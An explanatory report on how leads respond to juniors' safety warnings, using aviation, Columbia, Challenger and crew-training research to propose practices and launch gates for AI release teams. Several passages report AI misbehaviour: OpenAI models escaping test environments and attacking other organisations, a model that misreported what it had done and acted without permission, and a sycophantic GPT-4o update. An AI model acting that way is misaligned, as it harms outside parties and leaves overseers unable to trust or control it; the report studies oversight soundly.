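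- *Token listening* means agreeing in words but not in action. A pilot told a controller that he could see the traffic nearby, then collided with another aircraft that the controller had just warned him about.

The first four responses count as engaging with the concern. A listener who declines has considered what the speaker said, so a reasoned refusal can be good listening. If a junior doctor suggests the wrong diagnosis, agreeing with her would put the patient at risk. The refusal must also be respectful enough that she will speak up again.

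Someone in charge can engage with a concern and still give the wrong answer. The controller's reply to Air Canada Flight 759 counts as elaborating, because he gave the crew relevant information, but it reassured them when they were about to land on a taxiway. Pandolfo and colleagues argue that conversation prevents accidents by giving everyone the same accurate picture of the situation, but this exchange left both the controller and the crew with an inaccurate one until someone else intervened.

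EARS therefore also covers what people do after a poor response. The speaker may *escalate*, which here means repeating the concern more urgently to the same listener, or a third person may *amplify* the concern, as the pilot on the taxiway did.

The tool is better at identifying good responses than bad ones. In the test on 110 transcripts, *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* reports an overall agreement score of 0.77 among three coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the scores were only 0.24 for declining, 0.21 for token listening and 0.19 for dismissing. One coder found 51 cases of declining, another found 72 and the third found only two. Such responses were rare, so the coders had little practice with them. They may also be hard to recognise from words alone. Whether a refusal was reasoned depends partly on what the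 listener was thinking, and people can recognise token listening only when the promised action doesn't happen.

Ignoring a warning is rare in cockpits, but it can be common elsewhere. In the scandal over neglected patients at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, the most common response to a complaint was to acknowledge it and do nothing. Pilots train in communication, hear each other directly and may die if they ignore a good warning. A manager at an AI company usually receives a concern as one message among many, and a bad decision won't put him in immediate physical danger, so his responses may be more like the hospital's.

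### The requests for pictures of *Columbia*

In the case of the space shuttle *Columbia*, managers had days to respond. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported later that year, counted three separate requests for images. One came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. On 21 January he emailed an engineering manager to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. Rocha was an experienced engineer, but he had no authority to order the images.

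Linda Ham chaired the team that managed the mission. When she heard that someone was seeking images, she tried to find out who had a formal requirement for them. She found nobody and ended the effort on 22 January, without consulting the engineers who were assessing the damage. Their request had gone through engineering managers rather than the mission's chain of command, so the people she asked didn't know who wanted the images or why.

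In EARS terms, Ham did ask questions, but they were about who had requested the pictures. Asking what the pictures might show would have led her to the engineers' reasons. She had also said at a meeting the day before that there wasn't much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. People who believe a problem can't be fixed have little reason to investigate it. The Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough.

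Rocha then wrote a much blunter email, calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The order of events is unclear in the cockpit statistics, but in this case Rocha spoke up, received a poor response and then kept quiet.

The assessment team continued its analysis without pictures. Its members were uncertain about the result, but by the time their findings reached the mission managers, the message was that the foam posed no danger to the flight. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

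The Board criticised NASA for making engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of asking for proof that it was safe. Without pictures, the engineers couldn't show how badly they needed them. An AI engineer with missing test records could face the same problem if her lead asked for evidence that the missing runs contained something alarming.

As with the cockpit transcripts, investigators studied *Columbia* because it ended in disaster. The managers' judgement had some basis, since they remembered earlier flights on which foam had hit shuttles without destroying them. But a few pictures would have been an easy way to test it.

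### The warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported the closest known case at a leading AI laboratory. Months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations' systems, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

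They also said that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. Some had asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The reporters saw some of the messages, so the evidence for these warnings isn't only people's memories. The reporters did not describe the two employees as junior, and people who email top executives directly may well be senior.

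OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, dates the tests to July 2026 and states that OpenAI published a review of the incident on 26 August.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He accepted that it needed to move faster on security, and said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening its protections in research and testing.

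The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) carried the same story. The executives did reply, so "ignored" isn't quite accurate, but the employees had asked whether the monitoring was good enough, and the reported answer was about the release date. In EARS, this looks like dismissing. It could have been declining if the executives had weighed the risk and explained why they thought the existing monitoring was adequate, but nothing in the published account suggests they did.

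The case against the executives is incomplete. The account doesn't establish that closer monitoring would have prevented the attacks, although it might have revealed them sooner. When OpenAI later reviewed its records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed, which supports the employees' complaint. But one warning is easy to pick out in hindsight. Executives at a large company probably receive many concerns, and reporters rarely write about those that come to nothing. We can't judge how well OpenAI listened without knowing what happened to the rest. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it acknowledges in the article.

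Outsiders described similar treatment. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to show the weakness. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, another group reported a flaw that exposed private chats. The report made no progress until a member of the group contacted friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw. A junior engineer who is new to a company has few such contacts.

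The day before the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. This shows that the company could act on a warning even when doing so severely disrupted its schedule. But by then its models had already attacked other organisations, and the risk was much harder to dismiss. The two employees could point only to something that might happen, as is usually the case when people raise concerns before an incident.

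### Back to the missing records

The engineer in the invented example, two evenings from a release, also knows only that there may be a problem. Suppose she writes plainly to her lead that monitoring records are missing for 400 of the 1,000 runs, that these may be the longest runs, and that she needs two hours to check. If they are the longest, someone will have to decide whether to spend three days on a rerun. Her lead could respond in any of the six ways.

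| Response | What the lead does |
|---|---|
| Implementing | Gives her the two hours that evening and tells the person approving the release that the result may change |
| Declining | Explains that one server failed for an hour, that he has checked the missing runs and they were no longer than the others, and that a note in the write-up is enough |
| Questioning | Asks whether the missing runs have anything in common |
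| Elaborating | Mentions that the same software lost records before the last launch, and suggests where to look |
| Dismissing | Replies that the scores look fine and the date is fixed |
| Token listening | Thanks her, promises to look into it and returns to his other launch |

Declining and dismissing her concern lead to the same release on the same date, but only declining addresses her worry that the software might fail on long runs. The lead does this by explaining about the server. She can check his explanation herself, and it teaches her how to judge a similar gap next time. His reply about the date doesn't address her worry, since it would be the same however dangerous the missing runs were.

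Token listening may be the most likely bad response in an office, because it is polite and takes ten seconds. The lead may sincerely mean to look into the problem. It is also the hardest bad response to detect, since the engineer has every reason to think the lead is dealing with the problem. A cockpit crew can often see within seconds whether the captain has acted, but the engineer may not find out whether the lead has until after the release, unless they agree on who will check the runs and by when.

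If nothing has happened by then, she can repeat the concern more plainly, or ask a colleague who understands the test to back her up. A second person makes it harder for the lead to dismiss the concern as a newcomer's nerves. Both steps are easier if she wrote down the original concern, including the number of missing runs and what she asked for.

The lead can help by responding in a way that makes the engineer more likely to speak up again. If she spends the two hours and finds that the software failed at random, he has lost very little. He could thank her and put the result in the write-up, so that the approver knows someone checked. If he complains about the wasted evening instead, she may not mention the next gap in the records.

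## Crew resource management and whether it transfers

*Crew resource management* (CRM) is training that teaches crews to share information, divide work, challenge errors and decide together. Airlines introduced it in the 1980s because they decided not to rely on instinct, though some team leads do handle a junior colleague's concern well by instinct. Hospitals, armed forces and oil companies have since copied it. The main evaluations come from aircraft, operating theatres and simulators, so any estimate of CRM's effect on an AI release team is an inference.

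### From correcting captains to training crews

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when a light that should have confirmed its landing gear was locked did not come on. The captain circled for about an hour while he worked on the problem and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. His first officer and flight engineer both mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither made him see how urgent it was. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed short of the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

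In 1979 NASA held a workshop on accidents like this one, in which competent crews had communicated or divided work badly, or followed a captain who didn't listen. United started one of the first courses in 1981. Early courses tried to make captains less domineering and junior pilots more assertive. Trainers later focused on the whole crew, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management". According to the encyclopedia article *Crew resource management*, later versions built the training into ordinary flying procedures, and the current one is based on the idea that human error is inevitable.

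### What the courses teach

CRM training has no standard syllabus. Science Trends' *From aviation to healthcare*, which describes a review of 61 studies, warns that two hospital teams might learn different things under that name. *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training* (Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2011) describes a two-day Dutch course for intensive care staff, taught in groups of up to 15 drawn from every profession on the unit. In one exercise, participants heard a story and repeated it to someone else, which showed how quickly people forget or change parts of a message. Other courses add practice in a simulator. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* explains that trainees attempt a realistic emergency and then discuss their performance with an instructor, often with a video of it.

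One of the habits most courses teach is the *briefing*. Before the work starts, the team goes over the plan, agrees who will do what and mentions anything that might go wrong. Before a hacking evaluation, this might take ten minutes. One engineer confirms that she has tested every route to the internet, another agrees to watch the logs, and everyone learns which events should make them stop the run.

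Crews also learn to divide work so that one problem doesn't take up everyone's attention. Typically, one pilot flies while the other deals with the fault. If the captain of Flight 173 had left the landing gear to someone else, he might have monitored the fuel more closely. Crew members also practise saying what they see and what it means, for example "we have fuel for ten minutes", because a colleague may not have looked at the same gauge.

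In *closed-loop communication*, the receiver repeats the message back and the sender confirms that it is right. Suppose an engineer writes "please close outside access before the run" and a colleague replies with a thumbs-up. They may have different ideas of what "outside access" covers. If the colleague instead writes "I'll block all outgoing traffic except the package server by three o'clock", the engineer can object to the exception. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access in a similar way.

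After the work comes a *debriefing*, in which everyone can say what went well and what to change next time.

Courses pay less attention to deadline pressure. *Exploring human factors in the operating room* reviewed 27 training programmes for operating theatre staff. Of these, 25 covered communication, but only six covered psychological stress and six covered workload. A hospital course might therefore give AI engineers little help with the week before a release.

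### A graded challenge before a release

A *graded challenge* lets people start with a hint and become firmer in agreed steps. One version is PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency). TeamSTEPPS, an American course for health-care teams, teaches three phrases of increasing strength: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue".

TeamSTEPPS also teaches the *two-challenge rule*. Someone who gets no proper answer to a concern must raise it again and, if that fails too, take stronger action or go to someone more senior. The rule comes from aviation, where the other pilot takes the controls if the captain ignores two challenges, because the captain may be incapacitated.

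In this invented example, a team lead decides the evening before a release to raise a safety classifier's threshold so that it blocks fewer honest users. An engineer knows the team has tested the classifier against attacks only at the old threshold. Repeating the tests would take five hours.

| Step | What she might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Has anyone repeated the attack tests at the new threshold?" |
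| Alert | "We've only tested the old threshold, so we don't know how many attacks the new one lets through. I'm concerned about that." |
| Challenge | "I'm uncomfortable releasing with a setting we haven't tested. Let's keep the old threshold tonight while I rerun the tests. It'll take five hours." |
| Emergency | "This is a safety issue. I'm calling the person who approves the release to ask her to wait for the results. Please join the call." |

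The junior engineer stops as soon as the lead deals with her concern. The proposal in the third step is useful because he can accept it without postponing the release or admitting a mistake. If he refuses, she can't take over as a copilot could, so she needs to know who approves the release and how to reach that person in the evening.

The phrases work best if the lead has learned them too. A lead who hasn't may hear "I'm uncomfortable" as a remark about the junior's mood rather than a signal to stop and answer. Leads should therefore take the course with their juniors.

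### What trainees think of CRM

Researchers commonly judge training on Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels. They ask whether people liked the course, whether it changed their knowledge and attitudes, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results, such as fewer accidents. The evidence for CRM is strong at the lower levels and much weaker for accidents.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined the results of 16 evaluations. Participants generally liked the training, and their attitudes, knowledge and behaviour improved. The evaluations provided too little evidence to tell whether organisations became safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 evaluations in aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields, also described the training's impact as still undetermined.

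Even favourable survey answers need careful reading. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) covers the US Navy, where all aviators repeat CRM training every year. In 51,570 survey responses, about 83% agreed that their unit's CRM programme improved performance and safety. But about 85% of answers across all the survey's statements were favourable, so aviators rated CRM no more highly than the survey average.

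More than 500 naval aviators answered a questionnaire about their attitudes. Both junior and senior officers accepted that people should be assertive with their superiors. However, they tended to believe that they themselves performed as well in an emergency as at any other time, while recognising that other people didn't. An engineer who believed this about herself would see little reason to have a colleague check her work at midnight.

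The navy study also cites earlier research in which airline pilots' support for CRM declined over time, in one case despite repeat training.

### What trainees do differently

Researchers have to watch people work to get evidence about behaviour. *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions after a brief Crew Resource Management training* (Haffner, Mahling and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 57 final-year medical students in Germany. Each student led a team trying to revive a dummy. Unknown to the student, the other team members were tutors who had been told to press the chest too fast and not deeply enough. The students then took a ten-minute computer course on either CRM or medical ethics and led a second attempt.

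After the CRM course, 11 of 31 students (35.5%) corrected at least one of the errors, compared with two of 26 (7.7%) after the ethics course. Before the courses, fewer than 10% of either group had done so. That is a large improvement for ten minutes of training, but most of the CRM group still corrected neither error, and only four students corrected both. The students took the test soon after the course, so the effect might not last.

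The students were in charge, so they only had to correct people working under them. That makes the result more relevant to a team lead checking a junior's evaluation than to a junior challenging the lead.

Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested whether a 50-minute workshop on speaking up would lead experienced anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to do so more often. In a simulated operation, the participants faced problems caused by a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The 35 who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more in any of the three situations than the 36 who took it afterwards.

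The trial was so small that it could have missed a useful effect. If half of the untrained group would normally speak up and the workshop raised this to 70%, a trial of this size would more often than not fail to find a significant difference. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on a single short course. In discussions afterwards, participants said they had held back because they were unsure about the problem, respected a colleague's experience or feared the consequences. They also said that set wording or a second opinion made speaking up easier. So a phrase such as "I'm concerned" may help, even though teaching it isn't enough.

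Juniors may respond better to training than experienced staff do. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that training made residents more willing to speak up to other doctors in simulated childbirth emergencies. Residents may have fewer fixed habits, or the simulation may have felt more like a lesson in which they were supposed to speak.

Habits such as briefing seem easier to change. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a study in which surgical staff took a four-hour course. Afterward, they held more and better briefings and worked together better during real operations. The study included a comparison unit but didn't measure patient outcomes.

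The wider literature is encouraging but uneven. Buljac-Samardzic, Doekhie and van Wijngaarden (2020), in *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, reviewed 297 studies from 2008 to 2018. Most reported improvements, and the reviewers considered CRM and simulation among the most promising approaches. However, several studies had awkward results:

- Doctors, nurses and midwives improved after classroom training, but a group that also practised in a simulator did not.
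- Operating theatre teams worked together better after training, but had more small problems during operations.
- Hospital staff made fewer serious surgical errors, such as operating on the wrong part of the body, but the errors increased again after 14 months without further training.
- Surgical staff at a veterans' hospital at first reported improvement in all 27 areas in a survey. Later, speaking up, expressing disagreement and discussing errors were among the few areas that had slipped back.

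The last result is the most worrying for junior engineers, because the parts of CRM that teach people to challenge superiors may be the ones that fade. But it comes from a weak study based on what staff reported.

The research has been slow to improve. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, called for stronger studies that follow staff for longer and cover several hospitals. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, a review published in 2026, still found mostly before-and-after studies without a control group.

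### Whether CRM prevents deaths

The best-known evidence on outcomes comes from US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals. Between 2006 and 2008, 74 joined a CRM programme, while the other 34 had not yet joined.

Each hospital in the programme spent two months preparing, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Trainers coached each team by phone four times over the following year. The hospitals had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, guided by checklists. During briefings, some teams discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners or that they needed extra equipment.

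Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Deaths at the trained hospitals were therefore about 12% lower than if those hospitals had only matched the others' improvement (0.82 / 0.93 ≈ 0.88). A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range from a 25% reduction to a 4% increase, so the difference in this simple comparison could be due to chance.

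The groups also started from different points. Adjusted for patients' health, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 at the others. A hospital with an unusually bad year often improves the next year without changing anything. Neily and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing hospitals with similar starting death rates, size and complexity. In that analysis, the decline was about 50% greater at the trained hospitals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

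Two other results support the programme. Each extra three months of participation was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, and hospitals that held more briefings and debriefings improved more. However, hospitals weren't chosen at random, and they reported their own use of briefings. Well-run hospitals may have joined earlier, held more briefings and improved faster for other reasons.

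Even if the programme saved lives, the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the required briefings, checklists and year of coaching. An AI company that copied only the training day couldn't expect the same benefit. Leaders' support probably mattered too. The organisation's top management had ordered hospitals to take part, and AHRQ PSNet lists leadership support first among the programme's lessons.

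A navy study found no similar effect on accidents. O'Connor and colleagues counted 238 serious accidents involving helicopters and fighter-type aircraft from 1997 to 2007. Investigators had linked 68.9% of them to at least one failure of teamwork or another CRM skill. Neither the overall accident rate nor the rate of CRM-related accidents changed significantly over the 11 years.

This is weak evidence that CRM failed. The navy had introduced it in the late 1980s and had barely changed the basic course in the previous decade. If the training prevented the same share of accidents every year, the rate would stay flat. A comparison group without CRM could have revealed any benefit, but every aviator had to take the course. CRM-related accidents also averaged only about 15 a year, so chance alone would often move the yearly count by four in either direction.

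Airline travel has become far safer since 1981, but aircraft, warning systems and weather forecasts also improved. CRM may have contributed, but the trend alone doesn't show how much.

### Which parts suit a release team

A cockpit crew works side by side, with fixed roles and written procedures, and many of its hazards become visible within minutes. An AI release takes weeks and involves many teams, whose members may disagree about whether a hazard exists. A pilot who says that fuel is below the legal minimum can cite a number the captain accepts, but an engineer who says that a safeguard is too weak may have no such number, so her challenge could lead to a long argument.

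CRM can still be useful despite these differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. She argues that such comparisons can provide useful concepts and warnings even when the two fields differ greatly, and that learning why a policy wouldn't work for AI is also worthwhile. The same is true of CRM, because some of its habits depend much less on cockpit conditions than others.

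Some parts of a release resemble a flight or a surgical operation. A few people may work together for several hours to run a hacking evaluation or deploy a model, as on the night before the Codex launch, and something may visibly go wrong during that time. Briefings, a clear division of work and closed-loop communication should suit such a group with little change. The evidence from surgery is also most relevant to these parts of a release.

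Graded challenge needs more adjustment when an engineer raises a concern over several weeks. She might take the same concern to her lead on Monday, to the safety team on Wednesday and to a product manager on Friday. Each person hears it for the first time, so she may start again with a gentle question and never reach a firm challenge. A short written record of the concern, who has heard it and how they answered would let her continue from where she left off.

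Written records also help with closed-loop communication between teams, provided that the recipient restates the request and the sender remembers to read the reply.

Debriefing suffers most from slow feedback, because on the morning after a release nobody knows whether the model will cause harm. The team can still discuss which checks ran late and who couldn't reach whom, then meet again after a few months of monitoring. A company runs far more evaluations than releases, so debriefing after every evaluation would give junior engineers many more chances to learn.

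Rapid growth is another difficulty. If everyone at OpenAI had taken a CRM course at the start of the year in which its staff roughly tripled, about two-thirds of the staff would have been untrained by the end of that year, even if nobody had left. Airlines have a similar problem because pilots often fly with colleagues they have never met. They manage it by teaching everyone the same procedures and repeating the training. An AI company could train newcomers when they join, then give everyone short refreshers.

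AI companies would struggle to find time for this training near a release. The veterans' hospitals made a serious commitment by closing their operating theatres for a day, and the equivalent for an AI company might be to stop release work for a day. Kemper and colleagues approached 12 Dutch intensive care units about their course, and most were interested but couldn't pay for it in time. The leading AI companies have more money, so the main drawback for them would be the delay.

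### The organisation around the team

Even a well-trained team depends on the rest of its company. A *high-reliability organisation* does dangerous work for long periods with almost no serious errors. Aviation and nuclear power are the usual examples. Serou, Sahota and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, list several traits these organisations share. In an emergency, the person with the most relevant expertise makes the decisions, whatever their rank. Managers talk often to front-line staff, staff train continually, and there are backup systems. People also treat small irregularities and near misses as signs of trouble, which researchers call *preoccupation with failure*.

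In an AI company, giving decisions to the person with expertise could mean letting a second-year engineer stop a faulty evaluation because she built it and understands the fault. Preoccupation with failure would mean investigating missing logs even when the scores look good.

Showing that these traits cause reliability is harder. Much of the research describes organisations that already had good safety records, and others with the same traits may have had accidents. The label is also applied loosely. Serou and colleagues' review of 25 articles, for example, includes exercises that the oil company BP ran after an oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. The articles were too varied to combine statistically. Serou and colleagues found promise in debriefing, simulation, CRM and incident reporting, but couldn't recommend one over the others.

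*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of research to AI. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. The paper argues that an AI system can score well on every test and still be unsafe, because accidents also come from the way people, incentives and technology interact. It draws on disasters such as Chernobyl, where pressure to build reactors quickly led the Soviet nuclear industry to ignore design flaws.

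Kroll and colleagues warn companies that they cannot simply install a safety culture. They accept that team training can improve safety considerably when it helps people overcome rank and rigid roles. But they argue that a junior's objection will prevail only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, so a course in assertiveness would have done little for them.

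Kroll and colleagues are similarly cautious about appointing an official critic. They cite experiments in which a person assigned to argue against a plan had limited effect, especially when colleagues saw the dissent as an exercise. A junior engineer who gets this role for an afternoon has permission to object, but her colleagues can easily discount her objections. Kroll and colleagues think a critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

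Like the studies of air accidents, their argument relies mainly on cases that ended badly. Companies also shouldn't be discouraged from teaching particular skills by the claim that nobody can install a culture. Haffner's students improved after ten minutes of training. The Boston anaesthetists did not improve after 50 minutes, which fits the claim better, but Pian-Smith and colleagues' residents did improve after their training. A reasonable reading is that a course can teach people what to say and do, but managers still determine whether it is worthwhile for them to use what they learned.

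The technology industry has a precedent in *site reliability engineering*, the work of keeping large online services running. Kroll and colleagues credit it with changing how managers think about risk as well as how engineers build systems. Its central tool is the *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that time, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again.

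An engineer who wants to delay a launch can then point to a number her managers have already accepted, which doesn't take much rank or courage. Leaders can often override the budget, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues stress that the system works only because leaders commit to it in advance.

An error budget would be easy to adapt to some parts of AI testing. A company could decide, for example, that monitoring software may miss no more than 1% of test runs. It would be much harder to set a budget for the harm a model does. An outage is obvious within minutes and costs the company money, while harm from a model may not appear for months and may fall on other people. Site reliability engineering also accepts some failure as normal, which would be a poor approach to a model that might attack other people's computers.

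## Launch gates, checklists and the authority to stop

A launch gate applies the idea behind an error budget to a whole release. The company decides, while nobody is in a hurry, what must be true of a model before the public can use it, so an engineer who later finds a problem doesn't have to argue that such problems matter. The evidence for these rules comes mostly from surgery, manufacturing and spaceflight, along with a few AI releases that the companies themselves described.

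### What a gate has to settle

A gate for the invented monitoring example might look like this.

| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The monitoring software recorded at least 99% of the runs in every safety evaluation |
| Evidence | A count of recorded and missing runs, taken from the logs |
| Approver | A named head of testing, with a named deputy for evenings |
| Default | No release until the count is in and meets the condition |
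| Exceptions | Only the approver's own manager can grant one |
| Record | Who granted the exception, why, and what they knew at the time |

A vague condition, such as "monitoring is adequate", leaves the engineer to judge whether it has been met. The condition also has to cover the right work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before its models attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Under a rule like that, whoever classifies the work determines whether the rule applies.

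The approver shouldn't be the person responsible for meeting the launch date, which is one reason to give the job to a safety team. Some exceptions are sensible, since a limit set months earlier may turn out to be wrong. But the company should keep a record of them, so that people notice if it grants one at nearly every launch. That would mean either the limit is too strict or people have stopped taking it seriously.

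### The missing records at two gates

Two evenings before a release, an engineer has records for only 600 of her 1,000 test runs. Suppose her company releases on the planned date unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. To stop the release, she would have to show that the other 400 runs contain something alarming, which she can't do without their records. If her lead never opens her message about the missing records, the company will release the model as planned.

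Suppose the company uses the gate in the table. A count of 60% is below 99%, so the release stops, whether or not anyone is worried. The engineer can then spend two hours comparing the lengths of the runs. If the software dropped runs at random, she attaches her analysis and asks for an exception that evening. If it dropped the longest runs, the company needs the three-day rerun.

The second gate also helps when engineers don't mention a gap. Suppose ten launches have a gap like this one and engineers mention only five. With the first gate, the other five models go out without the approver knowing, whereas with the second the approver learns about all ten, because a release can't proceed without the count.

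Delaying by default wastes time when a gap is harmless. If nine of the ten gaps are harmless, resolving those nine takes 18 hours at two hours each, but 27 days if each needs a full three-day rerun. A gate therefore needs a quick way to resolve harmless cases. People can also satisfy a condition without reducing the risk. The engineer could replace the 400 missing runs with 400 short, easy ones. If the software recorded them all, the count would meet the condition, but the company would still know nothing about the long runs.

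In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability. After internal tests, the company said it "cannot rule out" that this ability had reached a critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused some internal work. DT Next reported that executives had earlier continued the tests when two employees questioned the company's monitoring.

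### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast low was 18°F (−8°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls inspecting the hardware from that launch a year earlier and finding that a lot of hot gas had blown past the seals.

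NASA had already delayed the Challenger launch five times when engineers warned that the risk had gone up significantly. Its officials objected that the engineers couldn't prove the O-rings would fail. Brian Russell, then a Thiokol program manager, calls this an impossible standard in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

NASA officials later said that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had some grounds, since seals had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F. But that night's discussion concentrated on flights with damage and left out the rest. When investigators later looked at all the flights together, they found O-ring damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on every colder launch.

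Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and four of them overruled the engineers. One of the four, vice president for engineering Robert Lund, testified that he had always had to defend a decision to launch, but that this time "we had to prove to them we weren't ready" (UPI, 1986). The Online Ethics Center's teaching notes suggest that the managers also feared losing their position as NASA's only supplier of the boosters. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

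Nobody had flown the boosters in temperatures anywhere near as cold as those forecast. If the rule had been to delay by default, that lack of data would have been enough to stop the launch. Instead, it weakened the case for waiting.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about Thiokol's first written recommendation, or that its engineers still opposed the launch. The Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who ran NASA's propulsion centre, said the reporting chain didn't require him to tell them. A rule that every overruled objection must go to the final approver in writing would have required that they be told.

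Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the schedule. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that NASA's push for 24 flights a year created pressure that contributed to unsafe launches. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that managers mostly followed NASA's normal procedures, after everyone had gradually come to accept O-ring damage over the years. If Vaughan is right, following the existing rules more strictly wouldn't have saved the crew. The five earlier delays also show that NASA did stop launches, at least for problems its rules already covered.

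### Doubts that fit no condition

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update was launched. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and so did an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these results and decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

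OpenAI's tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and false statements, but mainly to track its progress over time, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. The uneasy testers therefore had no agreed condition for stopping the launch that they could invoke. They had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers, much as Thiokol's engineers had too little data to satisfy NASA.

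OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight.

The testers were experienced, so the episode doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a newcomer with the same feeling. A company can't let every vague doubt stop a release for good, but it could let any tester's doubt trigger a short investigation. Spending one day asking GPT-4o to comment on bad plans might have given OpenAI a measurement of what felt "slightly off" to the testers.

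### A model that did not pass

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour, announcing on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

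The model had improved in other ways, including its persistence on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In 2025, OpenAI had let good results outweigh its testers' doubts, but this time it held the model back, even though its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, was the next day.

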